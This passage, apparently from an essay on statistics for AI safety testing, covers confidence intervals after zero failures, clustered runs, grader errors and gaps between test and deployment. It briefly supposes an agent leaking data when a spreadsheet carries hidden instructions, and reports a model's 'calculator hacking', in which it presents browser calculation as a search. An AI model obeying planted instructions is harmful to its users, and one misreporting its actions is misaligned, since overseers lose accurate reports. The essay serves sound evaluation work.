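An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with zero failures, because the estimate normally compares how much results vary between prompts with how much they vary between runs of one prompt, and here both are zero. If the correlation is 0, the upper end is 0.30%. If it is 1, the test amounts to 50 trials and the upper end is 5.7%. A clean test is likely in either case if the failure rate is low enough.

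When a test finds no failures, a standard error adjusted for clustering is still zero. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model with a prior on how much failure rates differ between groups of questions, and its intervals cover the true rate well in their simulations. But the prior has a median within-group correlation of about 0.6 and gives almost no probability to values as low as 0.05. After a test with no failures, it would largely determine how wide the interval is.

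Evaluators therefore have to take the correlation from other tests, where it can be very high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.74, 1,000 clean runs on 50 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. But programming problems vary greatly in difficulty and failures on them are common, so the correlation for rare safety failures could be quite different.

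Safety tests also provide some evidence that repeated runs of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 225 risky prompts three times each on four models, at the lowest randomness setting. One model failed in 31.9% of runs, but about two-thirds of its prompts had no failures. That is close to the 68% expected if each prompt either always failed or never failed, and well above the 32% expected if all runs were independent with the same failure rate.

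Outcomes still varied between runs of the same prompt. When Broadwater ran the prompts 20 to 100 times each, many that had looked safe after three runs sometimes failed. Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rate also rose with the number of runs per prompt. Extra runs should increase the share of prompts that have failed at least once, but they should not systematically raise the average failure rate if each run is an independent draw.

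Clustering matters less if the evaluator only wants to know about those 50 prompts. If θ is the average failure rate over the 50, the chance of seeing no failures is at most (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰ however unevenly the failures are spread, so the rule of three still holds. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for their coding results, where treating all runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, but twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

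An evaluator also has to state whether a count refers to prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in four of 328 cases. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore compute an interval for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience.

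### Mistakes by the grader

If a grader catches a share s of failures and never flags a harmless run, the chance of recording no failures in n runs is (1 − sθ)ⁿ. Every upper limit grows by a factor of 1/s. A grader that catches 80% of failures raises the upper limit of the shortest interval from 3.00/n to 3.75/n and the upper limit of the central interval from 3.69/n to 4.61/n.

Real graders can be better or much worse than this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI grader missed 13 of the 112 responses that people had labelled unsafe. Correcting for those misses would raise the upper end by 13%. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, of which 2.9% were harmful, and the grader caught only 48% of the harmful ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form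 Sensitivity* (2026), a simple program that searched responses for fixed pieces of text labelled under 1% of them unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, so a failure rate near zero can be entirely due to the grader's misses.

A test that finds no failures cannot show what share of failures the grader misses, because measuring that share requires known failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human-labelled responses to estimate the failure rate together with the grader's error rates. It restricts each error rate to a 75% credible interval, starting from a uniform prior. If the human-labelled set contains no failures, the posterior for the share of failures caught is still uniform, and its central 75% interval is 12.5% to 87.5%. If the grader catches only 12.5% of failures, the upper end of the reported failure-rate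 range should be eight times as high as it would be if the grader caught them all. Evaluators can get known failures by planting them or by labelling the output of a less safe model, but these may be easier to detect than the tested model's own failures.

Running the same grader several times helps little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten gradings of one item were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent gradings.

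Once a test has recorded failures, false alarms matter too. The GPT-5 grader that Hu and colleagues tested flagged 303 decisions as harmful, and 233 of these were false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. When failures are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can distort the count. A grader that flags 0.3% of harmless runs will record about three failures in 1,000 runs of an agent that never fails. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

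Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error with a formula that, for failures, becomes

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

This reverses the calculation behind the Santa Clara antibody study. The confidence interval also includes uncertainty about the grader's error rates, which can be the largest source of uncertainty. Suppose a grader flags three of 1,000 runs, and the only evidence about its accuracy is the comparison in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where it wrongly flagged one of 88 safe responses. The 95% interval for the true failure rate is 0% to 1.4%, while the central interval that ignores grading errors is 0.11% to 0.87%.

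The method relies on a bell-curve approximation, so it works poorly for a test with no flags. With the same grader and no flags in 1,000 runs, it gives an upper end of 1.1%. But a test with no flags had no false alarms, so only missed failures matter, and dividing 0.30% by the 88% of failures the grader catches gives an upper end of about 0.34%. When a test has only a few flags, the simplest solution is for people to read every flagged run, which removes the false alarms but does not find the missed failures.

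If there is a preset limit, an evaluator can adjust the limit instead of the results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into one on the flagged rate:

false-alarm rate + (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate) × limit

If a grader catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, a limit of one failure in 300 runs (0.333%) becomes a limit of 0.267% on the rate of detected failures. The shortest interval after 1,000 clean runs ends at 0.299%, so an agent that passed when the evaluator assumed perfect grading would now fail.

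### From the test to real use

These corrections all concern the failure rate under test conditions. Suppose the agent leaks data only when a spreadsheet contains hidden instructions, which happens in one in 10,000 test tasks but 5% of customers' tasks. Most tests of 1,000 runs would find no leaks, yet the agent could leak data in 5% of customers' tasks. As Kaur argues more generally, a test without failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test tasks relate to the real ones.

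Red-team prompts may also overstate the failure rate in ordinary use by a wide margin, because they are meant to make a system misbehave. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within the sets were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, however, and the prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

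Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well tests predict failures in use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in use after the model's release. In 13 comparisons where the rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 12 times. Tests made of prompts that had previously caused failures got it right only seven times, about as often as chance.

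Even these realistic forecasts had errors larger than the gap between the interval types. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The same AI graders measured the rates before and after release, so that factor may leave out mistakes they made both times. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

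The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate in use was 35.2. If the forecast had come from two cases in about 118,000 independent runs, the shortest 95% interval would have ended at 5.4 per 100,000 and the central one at 6.1, both far below the actual rate. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

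### When the interval type still matters

The prior and the interval type both affect the result less as failures accumulate, so the interval type matters most after zero or one failure. Missed failures, clustering and unrealistic test conditions can still distort the result after hundreds of recorded failures.

The choice of interval can also decide whether a system meets a preset limit, as in the one-in-300 example. A regulator can specify the prior, the prompts and the grader in advance but forget to specify the interval.

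Mixing interval types can also distort comparisons between reports. Suppose one evaluator reports a central interval after 1,000 clean runs, and another reports a shortest interval after 850 clean runs of a different agent. The upper ends are 0.37% and 0.35%, so the second agent looks slightly safer even though the evidence for its safety is weaker. Using the same interval type for both would correct the order.

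Using the same prompts and grader for both agents also makes a comparison fairer, but the grader's errors may not cancel out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying a single correction to both models could give a confident estimate that ranks the less accurate model higher.
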